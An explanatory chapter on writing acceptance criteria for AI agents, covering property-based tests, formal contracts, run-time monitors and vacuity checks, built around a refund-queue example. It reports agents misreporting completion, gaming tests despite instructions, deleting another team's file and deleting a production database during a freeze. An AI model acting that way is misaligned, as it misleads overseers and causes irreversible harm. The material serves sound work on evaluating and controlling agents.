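A criterion that requires only some output is usually too weak. One agent in the study by Wang and colleagues had to extend OpenWiki, a documentation tool, to report the effects of code changes. Its version ran, produced output in a readable format and reported the job as complete, but left four of the five required categories of output empty in every hidden case. A criterion that required output in each of the five categories would have caught this failure, which a criterion that required only some output would have missed.

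The floor, or minimum amount, is safest when it comes from the input. To repair the ledger check that accepted an empty ledger, Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded the identifier of every original transaction and required that none disappear. This also catches an agent that deletes only the awkward rows, or deletes ten and invents ten others to keep the count right. For the refund queue, the company can likewise copy the 200 request numbers before the agent starts and require a decision for each one. On a day with no requests, the floor is automatically zero.

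A minimum based on a guess about the output can cause correct work to be rejected. Suppose the company sees that 120 of these 200 requests qualify under the policy, and decides to require at least 110 grants from every future queue of 200. If each request independently has a 60% chance of qualifying, about one queue in 15 will contain fewer than 110 valid requests. An agent that decides such a queue correctly will fail, and it could pass only by paying people who don't qualify. A minimum of 100 would fail correct work in only about one queue in 600, but it would also pass an agent that wrongly turned down 20 of today's 120 valid requests. When the number of grants is unusually low, it is better to have a person review the work than to reject it automatically.

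Sometimes a criterion must specify which items the check has to examine, as well as require the work to exist. The legal-citation check described earlier searched only for reporters listed in its reference file, so it never examined the invented citation. Requiring a non-empty document would not have helped. The check needed to find every citation without using the reference file, for example by searching for the pattern of a volume number, an abbreviation and a page number, and then account for each one.

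Anthropic published an example grader for developers that checks every web address a research brief cites. It fetches each page, searches for the quoted words and checks that they support the claim. This means that the grader doesn't skip an invented source just because it is unfamiliar.

A check that finds every citation will also find unfamiliar ones, and refusing them all would again set the requirement too high. The invented case in the test cited "F.3d", a real and heavily used reporter (a published series of decisions) for US federal appeals, so a check that refused every reporter missing from its file would also have refused thousands of real cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat their reference files as incomplete and refuse only what the files contradict. That rule protects real citations but lets some invented ones through. Having a person review unfamiliar reporters would avoid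 both errors but take up that person's time.

### What must be true of the work

Criteria should cover every clause of the request, not just the examples that came with it. Wang and colleagues gave coding agents a full written requirement and two example cases, then tested the results on hidden cases that included clauses the examples left out. Eleven runs that had to build a product from scratch finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

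Many clauses sound like matters of opinion. An engineer at Anthropic who built a separate agent to evaluate designs first had to write criteria that turned subjective judgements into ones the evaluator could grade. Bhardwaj and colleagues went further and reduced such judgements to conditions that a program can compute. Each reduction loses something:

| Request | Condition the program computes | What the condition loses |
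|---|---|---|
| The objective is measurable | It has a numeric target, a unit and a date | Whether the target is worth reaching |
| The prose is readable | Sentences average 25 words or fewer | Whether the sentences make sense or follow from one another |
| The runbook (instructions for running a system) is complete | Seven required headings are present, each with text beneath it | Whether the instructions would work |
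| The privacy policy is complete | Six required phrases appear in the text | Whether the policy affirms or denies what each phrase describes |

In practice, checks that captured only part of a request passed defective documents. The check on objectives passed a document from which someone had deleted the vague objective instead of making it measurable. A check on data-processing terms accepted the required words even though they appeared in a sentence denying those terms. The runbook check originally looked only for headings, so it accepted seven headings with nothing under them. The developers fixed it but missed the same fault in three other checks until they tried a new kind of defective document. A fault in one check is therefore a reason to look for it in all the others.

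Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that judgement should go into writing the condition, which people can inspect once, rather than into a fresh decision on every attempt. This is persuasive for the measurable objective, because nobody can tell whether an objective has been met without a target and a date. It is much weaker for readable prose, because sentence length is only correlated with readability, and an agent can pass by cutting long sentences in half. The drafter should write down what each condition fails to capture and leave that to a judge or a human reviewer. The drafter can also require the work to satisfy both a fixed condition and a judge.

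### What must not change

Salesforce, describing a benchmark for agents that work on customer records, lists three kinds of evidence that an agent has done its job: the correct record changes, the intended workflow completes, "and nothing else does". Drafters easily forget the third because requests rarely mention it. The agent that freed up shared storage by deleting another team's file did what it was asked but failed this third test.

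Wang and colleagues build this into the form of the criterion. When a task is to extend an existing product, a result is satisfactory only if

μ = μ_new ∧ μ_reg

where μ_new means that the new behaviour works, μ_reg means that everything the product already did still works, and ∧ means "and". The two parts need each other. An agent that does nothing preserves everything, so a criterion about what must not change is always open to a vacuous pass and can never stand alone.

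Listing the changes the agent may make is safer than listing the ones it may not, because nobody can foresee every kind of damage. A program can compare the records before and after the run and fail the work if it finds any change that isn't on the list. In a live system, customers and staff also change records during the run, so the agent needs its own account to distinguish its changes from theirs.

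### Evidence the agent does not control

A check reads a value from the subject being judged and passes if that value meets a condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the check self-attested if the subject can determine the value whether or not it has the property in question. Such a check can be worthless even when its condition is exact. An existence obligation does not help, because nothing the check requires is missing.

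When a test replaces a real system with a stand-in, the stand-in has to reject whatever the real system rejects. In one example, a program installed a software package, and its test replaced the real computer with a stand-in that reported success for every installation. Many real systems reject that kind of installation, so the program passed the test but failed for users. After the developers rewrote the test to examine how the program chose where to install, the old program failed five of the seven cases. A refund desk could make the same mistake by testing its agent against a practice payment system that accepts every refund, including a second refund of the same purchase.

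In another example, every pass had to come with a written reason. The checking program tested whether the reason was blank by running a function that belonged to the reason itself, so someone could make a blank reason whose function returned "not blank". Bhardwaj and colleagues sum up the remedy as "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself", which here meant using the programming language's own function for the test.

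For an agent, this means relying on records that other systems keep. For example, the payment processor's record is evidence that a customer received money, but the agent's log entry "refund sent" is not. Agents' final reports are an especially poor source. Wang and colleagues compared 61 of them with the records of the work, and in nine the agent claimed completions that the records contradicted. No report in which an agent admitted partial failure was wrong, so an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success.

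Reading the work is also weaker evidence than using it. In the same study, a language model rated the source code of the products that agents had built from scratch. With the weakest agent excluded, products that scored zero in use received an average code rating of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for products that scored above zero.

The agent must also be unable to alter the evidence. Before a run begins, Bhardwaj and colleagues separate the files the agent may write from those it may not. The agent may write its own work, but not the checking program, the reference data or the settings that determine which tests run. The software checks the protected files for changes after every turn.

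This division also determines what a missing file means. If the agent's file is missing or empty, the work has failed, but if the reference data is missing, the check could not run and someone must repair the check. Twenty-four of the authors' checking programs had wrongly reported that they could not run, rather than that the work had failed, when the agent handed in an empty or garbled file.

### Prohibitions in the prompt

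A prohibition in the prompt, such as the ban on deleting ledger rows, is only a request, which the agent may ignore. In *Building to the Test*, GPT-5.5 was told not to treat the tests as the goal and not to build a monolithic demo, but it bypassed most of the library in both runs where it had these instructions and used the tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues also recount a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a company's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but nothing in the system enforced it.

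The prohibition should stay in the prompt as well, because an honest agent needs to know the rules. In the same paper, two of the seven programs that assembled the prompts had left out the list of forbidden actions, so agents lost attempts for breaking rules they had never seen.

Checking only the finished work is too late to enforce some prohibitions. Rejecting the work does not restore a deleted database or recover money paid to the wrong person, so the system has to block such actions before they happen. Checks for harmless mistakes, such as a forbidden phrase in a draft letter, can wait until the end.

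Writing a limit into a settings file does not enforce it. All 69 tasks in the catalogue of Bhardwaj and colleagues declared a maximum running time, but the software checked the limit only between attempts, so one task with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300. The limits were also unrealistic. Most tasks allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, although a single turn by a real agent took a median of 48 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the limit had never stopped anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask of every limit which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it, since a limit without such a test may not be enforced at all.

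### Criteria for the refund queue

The refund agent can meet the obvious criterion, "every refund issued follows the policy", by issuing no refunds. The six steps give a longer list of criteria. The deliverable is a decision on each request and any payment that follows from it, and the users are the customers.

| Name | Criterion | Kind of check | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every request number copied from the queue beforehand has exactly one decision, to grant or refuse | Property-based test | It must hold for any queue, and a program can generate queues that are long, empty or full of duplicates |
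| Clear cases | On invented requests with clear facts, the agent grants what the current policy grants and refuses what it refuses | Property-based test | Whoever designs the invented requests can work out the right decisions in advance |
| Payments | Every grant has exactly one payment, no larger than the customer's purchase, and no refusal has any | Formal contract | A contract can block a wrong payment before money moves and confirm afterwards that the right one arrived |
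| No other changes | The agent's account changes only the decisions, payments and letters for these requests | Formal contract | The permitted actions are few enough to list, and a program can block the rest |
| Reasons | Each refusal letter gives the policy clause that applies and the fact that brings the request under it | Rubric scored by a language model | Many wordings are acceptable, so a program cannot compare the letter with a fixed text |
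| Live decisions | Reviewers agree with a stated share of a random sample of grants and of a random sample of refusals | Sampled human review | Real requests contain unclear facts, and nobody has the right answers in advance |

Coverage and the two contracts should also run on the real queue every day, because a pass on invented queues does not show that today's work exists.

The wording also needs to be tested. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests giving a specification to two engineers, or two independent language models, and comparing the visible behaviour of what they build. Where the results differ, the wording is ambiguous. "The current policy" would probably fail this test. One reader might apply the policy in force at the time of purchase and another the one in force when the customer asked for the refund, and they would decide differently on purchases made just before a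 policy change.

A language model can also write the first draft of the criteria. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) treats such drafts as candidates that a person must select, edit or approve, and uses disagreement between models to identify where closer review is needed. Agreement is weaker evidence because two models can leave out the same requirement.

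Before using the list, the company can work out how some bad agents would fare:

| Criterion | Never opens the queue | Refuses every request | Follows last year's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Clear cases | Fails | Fails | Fails if the cases cover clauses that have changed |
| Payments | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No other changes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
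| Reasons | Passes, with no letters to judge | Fails on valid claims | Fails where the clause has changed |
| Live decisions | Passes, with nothing to sample | Fails | Fails if the sample contains enough affected requests |

The idle agent passes four of the six, so a company that averaged the results would give it 67%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by multiplying a product's average satisfaction of the requirement by V, which is 1 if the product meets the basic conditions of delivery and 0 if it does not. With Coverage as V, the idle agent scores zero. The agent that refuses everything still gets V = 1 and passes half the list, so the company should accept a day's work only if it passes all six. The agent that follows last year's policy is the hardest to catch. The invented requests will expose it only if they include some with different correct outcomes under the old and new policies.

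## Property-based tests

An example test checks one input against one expected output, so an agent can pass it by hard-coding that output. A property-based test checks whether a general rule, called a property, holds for many generated inputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method with a small tool for Haskell. Many other languages now have similar libraries, such as Hypothesis for Python.

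The tester writes the property and a generator, which is a program that produces random inputs of the right kind. The library then searches for a counterexample, an input on which the property is false. For example, joining two lists and reversing the result should give the reversed second list followed by the reversed first. When Claessen and Hughes write that rule with the two lists in the wrong order, QuickCheck reports the lists [2] and [-2, 1] as a counterexample after one test. QuickCheck begins with small inputs and gradually makes them larger. If it finds no counterexample in 100 tests, it reports a pass.

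A random counterexample can be large and mostly irrelevant to the fault. Andy Gill, an early user, extended QuickCheck to look for a smaller input that still fails the test, a step now called shrinking. In an example from QuickCheck's current documentation, the false claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged fails after three tests, and three rounds of shrinking reduce the counterexample to [0, 1]. A failing queue of 200 refund requests might shrink to a single request made on the last day the policy allows.

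### Sorting and the empty list

Suppose an agent must write a program that sorts a list of integers. The obvious property to test is that the output is in order, but a program can drop elements and still satisfy it, as *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin et al., 2026) points out. A program that always returns an empty list would pass on every input, because an empty list is in order, so running more tests would not help.

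A second property requires the output to have the same elements as the input, so an empty output now fails for every input except an empty one, where it is correct. This property is an existence obligation, and the input determines the minimum the output must contain.

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
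    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The `@given` line makes Hypothesis generate lists of integers. The first assertion checks the order, and the second checks that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input.

A property-based test for a sorting program needs to count repeated elements. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that picks one element, sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, and drops any others equal to the one it picked, so it turns [1, 1] into [1]. A test that compared the input and output as sets, which ignore repeats, would pass this program. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) includes that weaker comparison as an example property for sorting in its prompt for an agent that writes property-based tests.

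### Properties that test almost nothing

Many properties hold only under a condition. For example, inserting a number into a list should give an ordered list if the list was already ordered. QuickCheck discards inputs that don't meet the condition and generates others, up to a limit. When Claessen and Hughes tested this property, QuickCheck ran out of attempts after only 64 valid inputs.

Even 100 valid inputs can be weak evidence. In another run of the same test, 49 of the 100 lists were empty and 32 had one element, so only 19 could have exposed a program that fails on longer lists. The condition that lists be ordered had filtered out most of the longer ones, because lists of zero or one element are always ordered, but only half of random two-element lists are, and the share keeps falling as lists get longer.

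The same thing happened in a larger test. Claessen and Hughes wrote a unifier, a program that tries to make two expressions identical by filling in their variables. Many of its properties apply only when it succeeds. It nearly always succeeds when one expression is just a variable, and over 95% of the valid test cases were this trivial kind. Every property passed, which Claessen and Hughes call "a false sense of security".

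A property-based test can also pass because its generator can't produce an input that would fail. QuickCheck's documentation warns that the claim "x equals y" can pass 100 tests if the tester doesn't specify the types of x and y. Haskell's interactive interpreter then picks a type with only one possible value, so x always equals y.

An ordinary `if` statement can hide the fact that an assertion never ran. Suppose the refund policy excludes gift cards, and a test checks for a refusal only if the purchase was a gift card. If the generator never produces a gift card, the assertion never runs and Hypothesis counts every input as a pass. Its `assume` function is safer here because it discards inputs that fail a condition, so the library can track how many reach the assertion.

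`assume` can also remove the inputs that would expose a fault. Jing and colleagues sampled failures by language models told to write property-based tests and found this problem in 31% of them. In one case, the fault appeared only when two values were equal, but the model had written `assume(val1 != val2)`. Another 31% of the failures came from generators with the wrong range, such as one that left out the control characters needed to trigger the fault.

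Sometimes a test discards inputs based on how the program under test responds to them. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of the database PostgreSQL that discards every query the database rejects, so it cannot detect when the database rejects a valid query. A refund test that skipped requests the agent had marked "unable to process" would have the same weakness, because the agent could avoid being tested on any request it was likely to get wrong.

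### Making the hard cases appear

Counting discarded inputs is the simplest remedy. Hypothesis' *Details and advanced features* says that a test fails if the library can't find enough inputs that satisfy its assumptions. Hypothesis' *Health checks* describes a separate warning for tests that filter out too many inputs. These limits work only if people leave them in place. QuickCheck's documentation includes a test of a chatroom where users must log in before doing anything else. With the limit raised to 1,000 discards per valid input, the test passed after 2,775 discards, but 60% of the valid command sequences were empty.

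Discard counts would not have exposed the trivial unifier tests, because those inputs were valid. Catching such tests requires a coverage requirement, which sets a minimum share of test cases for each important kind of input. In QuickCheck, `cover` only prints a warning when the share is too low. Adding `checkCoverage` runs enough tests to rule out chance, then fails the property if the share is too low. For the refund agent, the company might require at least 40% clear grants, 40% clear refusals and 10% requests within a day of the deadline.

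A coverage requirement helps only with kinds of input that someone thought to list. It would not have caught `assume(val1 != val2)` unless the tester already suspected that equal values mattered. A useful rule is to exclude an input only when it is invalid under the specification. Jing and colleagues suggest warning models against filtering out suspicious inputs, but they have not tested the warning.

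The most thorough remedy is a generator that builds inputs to satisfy the condition, so that it discards few or none. Claessen and Hughes replaced random lists with a generator of ordered lists. For the unifier, they made two versions of one random expression by replacing different parts of it with variables, which cut the trivial cases to between 20% and 25%. Where possible, Hypothesis's built-in generators also construct inputs that meet a condition instead of rejecting those that don't.

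*Generating provably solvable instances for testing solvers* (2026) describes a way to test programs that solve puzzles. The generator picks a solution first, then builds a puzzle to fit it. If the program finds no solution, the tester knows it is wrong without needing a second solver. The method works less well for puzzles with no solution, for which the post finds few satisfying properties to test.

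Refund requests are easier because the generator can choose the correct decision first and then build a request to fit it. To create a request that should be granted, it picks a policy clause and fills in facts that meet every condition. To create one that should be refused, it takes a request that should be granted and breaks one condition, making sure that no other clause would allow the refund.

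### How many inputs are enough

Suppose a fault appears on a share p of the inputs that the generator produces. One random input misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of inputs that trigger the fault | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
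| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

If each random input has probability p of exposing a fault, a test needs about 3/p inputs for a 95% chance of finding it. The exact number is 299 when p is 1% and 2,995 when p is 0.1%. Only inputs that test the property count towards these totals, so if 95 of 100 inputs are trivial, only 5 count.

Testing thousands of inputs is quick when each runs a small function, but an agent may take minutes over each one. It is usually faster to change the generator so that each input is more likely to expose a fault than to run more inputs. Suppose the refund agent fails only on requests made on the last day allowed. If the generator spreads requests evenly over 1,000 days, one in 1,000 falls on that day, and a run of 100 requests has a 9.5% chance of exposing the fault. If the generator places one request in 20 on that day, the chance rises to 99.4%.

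The formula assumes that the agent fails on every triggering input. If it fails on only half of them, p is halved. The formula also assumes that inputs are independent, so requests that the agent decides together in one long session may provide less evidence than the same number of independent requests.

### Properties for agents

An agent's work often depends on the order of its actions, so the generator can produce sequences of events instead of single inputs. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose tests that check these sequences for forbidden steps, such as paying twice or refunding a payment the company never collected. For the refund queue, the events could include a payment that times out, a retry and a second request for the same purchase. After any sequence, each granted request should have exactly one payment.

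Sequences of actions are easy to test too narrowly. In a study of three small services, Sion and April planted 46 faults and compared two sets of tests. The agent that built each service wrote one set, and a second agent using the same model wrote the other, starting from the specification in a fresh session. Both agents could write properties and ordinary examples. The second agent's tests did better on 11 faults and worse on one. Two faults tied information to a login session instead of the user, which matters only if someone logs in again partway through. The building agent's tests never caught either fault in five runs, while the second agent's tests caught them in 6 of 10 opportunities.

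A test can also compare the work with a reference model, a simpler program that computes the right answer. Naziri and colleagues describe an agent that tested cronie, a program that runs jobs at scheduled times. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the behavior described in cronie's manual, then compared its output with cronie's on random schedules. For a schedule that should have run every second day from Sunday, cronie also listed a run at midnight on Monday. For the refund agent, the model could be a short program that applies the clear clauses of the policy. Someone other than the agent should write it, because an agent that misread the policy would probably repeat the mistake in the model.

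When nobody has a reference model, a metamorphic property can compare related runs. It says how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. One of the tests in the same study checks that a language model's answer to a request doesn't depend on which other requests the server is handling. The tester needs no correct answer for this, only two answers to compare. Two metamorphic properties for the refund queue are:

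```python
@given(clear_request(), other_names())
def test_name_makes_no_difference(request, name):
    first = decide(request)
    second = decide(replace(request, name=name))
    assert first in ("grant", "refuse")
    assert second == first

@given(grantable_request())
def test_deadline_makes_a_difference(request):
    late = move_past_deadline(request)
    assert decide(request) == "grant"
    assert decide(late) == "refuse"
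```

Here `decide` gives the agent one request in a fresh copy of the refund system and reads its decision from the records. The first property is that changing only the customer's name must not change the decision. Without its first assertion, an idle agent would pass, because two missing decisions are equal. An agent that refuses everyone still passes. The second property takes a request that qualifies under the policy and moves it past the deadline, so an agent that always gives the same answer must fail one of the property's two assertions. The generator must avoid requests that qualify under an exception to the deadline, such as one for faulty goods.

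A list of real names from many countries is a better source of customer names than random strings of letters. Random strings would rarely resemble real names, so a test that used them could miss an agent that treats customers differently based on the nationality their names suggest.

Agents can also answer the same request differently on different runs. If an agent decides 2% of clear requests wrongly at random, its two decisions will differ in about 4% of pairs. A test that requires all 100 pairs to match will then fail 98% of the time because of these errors, even if the name has no effect. Running the same number of pairs with the name unchanged shows how much of the difference is due to chance. Random behaviour also makes shrinking less reliable, since a smaller request may pass by luck.

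### How well language models write these tests

Jing and colleagues built PBT-Bench to measure this skill. It has 100 problems based on 40 Python libraries, with 365 planted bugs that ordinary random inputs rarely trigger. The model reads a library's documentation and writes tests. A bug counts as found if at least one test fails on the faulty library and passes once the researchers remove that bug.

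When told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, models found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. The evaluation did not include the strongest models of December 2026. Compared with an open-ended request for a failing test, the instructions changed the share of bugs found by between -8 percentage points (Grok 4.1 Fast) and +42 (Claude Opus 4.8). Opus 4.8 could already write good property-based tests, but when given the open-ended request, it usually stopped after exposing one bug and found only 39.3% of the total. So anyone who asks a model for tests should say that the tests must cover the whole specification.

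Combining tests also helped. The best pairing of model and prompt found 86.8% of the bugs in at least two of three runs. Adding the same model's tests from the open-ended prompt, all of which were ordinary example tests, raised this to 95.1%. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on 16 faulty programs, where property-based tests and example tests each caught 11 but together caught 13.

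PBT-Bench uses bugs chosen because property-based tests could find them. Two other studies looked for unknown bugs in real software. Maaz and colleagues ran an agent on 100 Python packages, which produced 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 and judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% both valid and worth reporting. They drew the 50 from the four-fifths that a model had scored highest, so the share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower. Of the 21 reports with the top score on a later scale, 18 were valid. In one of the bugs, a function that should have split a dictionary into pieces returned the first piece repeatedly. A test exposed it by checking that the pieces recombined into the original dictionary.

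In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues tested ten programs, including databases, compilers and the machine-learning library PyTorch, and submitted 180 bug reports. Developers confirmed 109, of which 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports. They rejected only 3 and had not yet answered the other 68. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The rest concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only if it specifies what the right result looks like.

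The low rejection rate reflects careful screening, since each bug was reproduced before it was reported. In a separate sample of 30 unscreened failures from the same agent's tests, only 9 were real faults. In most of the others, the test required behavior that the program had never guaranteed. A property is therefore good for finding problems, but its failures need checking before they count against the work.

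When a single failure blocks the work, a few wrong properties can block many correct programs. In the study by Sion and April, only 0.7% of the second agent's tests were wrong, but if a release had required every test to pass, those tests would have blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 trials. This follows from the formula for finding faults. If each of 100 tests has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%.

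### Fresh inputs against memorised answers

Fresh random inputs are a strong defence against stored answers, such as those of the SpecBench "compiler". If 60% of new requests deserve a refund, the refund agent that stored 20 sample answers and refuses everything else has an 84% chance of failing on at least one of the first two. Storing the answer to each counterexample doesn't help it much, because the next run will produce different requests that expose the same fault.

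The inputs have to be new to the agent. A random generator produces the same inputs whenever it starts from the same seed, the number that sets its sequence, so the company should choose the seed after the agent has finished its work. It should also keep the reference model where the agent can't read it. New inputs don't fix a weak property, because the program that always returns an empty list can pass it without memorising anything.

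### What properties cannot express

A property can only cover behavior that the test can observe. cronie's manual explains which lines in a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it interpreted a line. One agent in the study by Naziri and colleagues worked around this by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum cronie allows, and then adding the line in question. An error meant that cronie had interpreted the line as a setting, which exceeded the limit. Few systems allow this kind of workaround. At the refund desk, a correct decision doesn't show whether the agent read the customer's evidence or guessed.

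Some requirements have no precise condition to test. A program can check that a refusal letter names a policy clause, but not that a disappointed customer would understand the explanation. The name property still applies to real requests with unclear facts, but an agent could satisfy it by treating every customer alike while deciding every request wrongly.

A property can also accurately test the wrong requirement. The agent in the study by Maaz and colleagues reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. Sion and April argue that testing against a specification cannot show whether it matches what people wanted, so a person has to approve the specification.

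A pass means only that the search found no counterexample. For a rare but expensive mistake, such as paying a refund to the wrong account, the company may also want a formal contract.

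## Formal contracts

A formal contract states what must hold before, during and after an action, in a language that a program can evaluate, so the program can refuse an action that would break the contract. This can stop the refund agent from paying the wrong account in the live system, whereas a property-based test can only show that the agent sometimes does so. For some software, a program can also prove in advance that no action will ever break the contract.

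### The parts of a contract

A precondition must hold before an action starts, and a postcondition must hold when it ends. An invariant must hold at every point in a process, such as a whole day's work. A frame condition lists what an action may change, and everything else must stay as it was.

A contract for the refund agent might look like this:

```
Queue = the request numbers copied before the agent starts

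action decide(r, d)
  requires    r in Queue and decision(r) == none
  requires    d == grant or d == refuse
  ensures     decision(r) == d
  may change  decision(r)

action pay(r, amount, account)
  requires    r in Queue and decision(r) == grant
  requires    payments(r) == 0
  requires    0 < amount <= price(r)
  requires    account == account_that_paid(r)
  ensures     payments(r) == 1
  may change  payments(r)

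at every moment, for every r in Queue
  invariant   payments(r) <= 1
  invariant   if decision(r) == refuse then payments(r) == 0

over the whole day, for every r in Queue
  r is eventually decided
  if r is granted, r is eventually paid
```

A full version would add an action for sending letters, and it would take the number of payments from the payment processor's records.

Without the last two lines, an agent that never opens the queue would satisfy the contract. The conditions on `decide` and `pay` apply only when the agent uses those actions, and both invariants hold while there are no payments. The line "r is eventually decided" is the existence obligation. An agent that refuses all 200 requests still satisfies the full contract, because the contract doesn't require decisions to follow the refund policy. The invented requests with clear facts are needed to check whether they do.

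### Proof and enforcement

There are two ways to use a contract. A proof shows, before the code runs, that the code meets the contract on every input the precondition allows. Enforcement checks the contract during each run and reacts to violations. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization* that run-time checks detect an error only when something triggers it, while proofs need richer specifications and more sophisticated automation.

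Dafny is a programming language designed for proof. The programmer writes preconditions after `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`, and Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies them. A language model has no source code of this kind to verify. At the refund desk, proof can cover the software around the model, such as the payment program, or a written plan that the model is supposed to follow, but the model's own actions need enforcement instead.

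A run-time monitor can block a payment that breaks a precondition, but it can detect a broken postcondition only after the action.

A monitor also can't make an idle agent work. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) explains why "eventually" is difficult to enforce. While the agent is running, it might still decide an open request, so an unfinished log can never prove a violation. The paper's monitor, ContrAgent, keeps the obligation open, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still does nothing. An agent that runs continuously has no end of session, so its contract should replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as two working days.

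### A system that enforces contracts on agents

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines proof and enforcement. A language model drafted contracts for each tool, along with rules about sequences of tool calls, and the researchers checked and corrected them. One rule requires an airline agent to confirm, before it cancels a reservation, that none of the reservation's flights has been flown. Another requires the refund amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't invent a figure.

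Before acting, the agent writes a plan in a small formal language. Dafny then tries to prove that every call in the plan meets the tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. If the proof fails, the agent revises the plan, up to a limit. The agent then carries out the task, guided by the plan, while a monitor tests each proposed call and blocks any that would break a rule. When a call is blocked, the agent can use the plan to find other options.

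He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks and counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. With SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternative. The alternatives included two other rule-based monitors and a language model that judged each action.

No agent using SOTERIA broke a rule in any task, but the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. If a rule were missing, the monitor wouldn't block actions that broke it, and those actions wouldn't count as violations. The researchers found and corrected some missing and wrongly written rules while auditing the results.

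An agent can also follow every rule and get little done. On a third set of tasks, which involved long sequences of work with files and documents, agents using SOTERIA again had no violations, but they completed between 9.3% and 18.6% of the tasks. Opus 4.6 without any safeguards completed 30.2% of these tasks, but completed only 11.6% without a violation. With SOTERIA it completed 18.6%, all without violations.

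In simulated customer-service tasks, Xiao and colleagues measured success on the tasks that the written procedure allowed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks that the agent did not carry out. An agent that did nothing would therefore score 100% for safety.

| Safeguard | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
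| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second language model matched ContrAgent on safety, but it blocked most of the legitimate work.

SOTERIA's results also show how much the proof and the monitor each contribute. On the airline tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini followed every rule in 74% of tasks when it had an unproved plan and in 80% when Dafny had checked the plan. Adding the monitor raised this to 100%. Dafny fully verified 65 of 68 plans in a related test, so most of the remaining violations probably came from the agent departing from a sound plan, which a proof alone can't prevent.

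### Vacuity in model checking

Researchers first studied vacuous passes systematically in model checking. A model checker explores every reachable state of a system model to determine whether a formula holds. The standard example of a vacuous pass is the rule that every request is eventually granted, which holds in a system that never receives a request. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) recount that IBM researchers in the 1990s typically saw 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The researchers found that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

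The method for detecting vacuity is to replace part of the formula and check it again:

1. Check the original formula. Continue only if it holds.
2. Choose a part of the formula and count the negations that apply to it. "If p then q" means "not p, or q", so it puts one negation on p and none on q. An even count makes the part positive, and an odd count makes it negative.
3. Replace a positive part with "false" or a negative part with "true". Either change makes the whole formula as hard to satisfy as that part can make it.
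4. Check the new formula. If it still holds, the part made no difference and the original pass was vacuous.

Suppose the company writes the rule for request 17 as G(opened → F decided), where G means "at every point in the log" and F means "at this point or a later one". A working agent produces the log "opened, decided, letter sent", while an idle agent produces "session started, session ended".

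| Formula | Working agent | Idle agent |
|---|---|---|
| G(opened → F decided) | Holds | Holds |
| G(opened → false), meaning that nobody ever opens the request | Fails | Holds |
| G(true → F decided), meaning that a decision is always still to come | Fails | Fails |

The second row replaces "F decided", which is positive, and the third replaces "opened", which is negative. For the idle agent, the second formula still holds, so the agent passed the original rule vacuously, by never opening the request. For the working agent, both replacement formulas fail, so both parts of the rule mattered.

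The obligation begins when the agent opens the request, so the agent controls whether it has an obligation. The fix is to start the rule from a "received" entry that the queue writes before the agent begins. The idle agent's log then contains "received" but no decision, so the original formula fails. The formula still passes vacuously on a day when no requests arrive, but that is harmless.

The replacement method is reliable when the chosen part appears only once. In the rule "if p is true now, it will be true at the next step", p appears once negatively and once positively, so neither "true" nor "false" is the right replacement for both. Gurfinkel and Chechik develop a definition of vacuity that covers such cases. Testing for vacuity under this definition can take much more computation than ordinary model checking, though it is no harder for several useful classes of formula.

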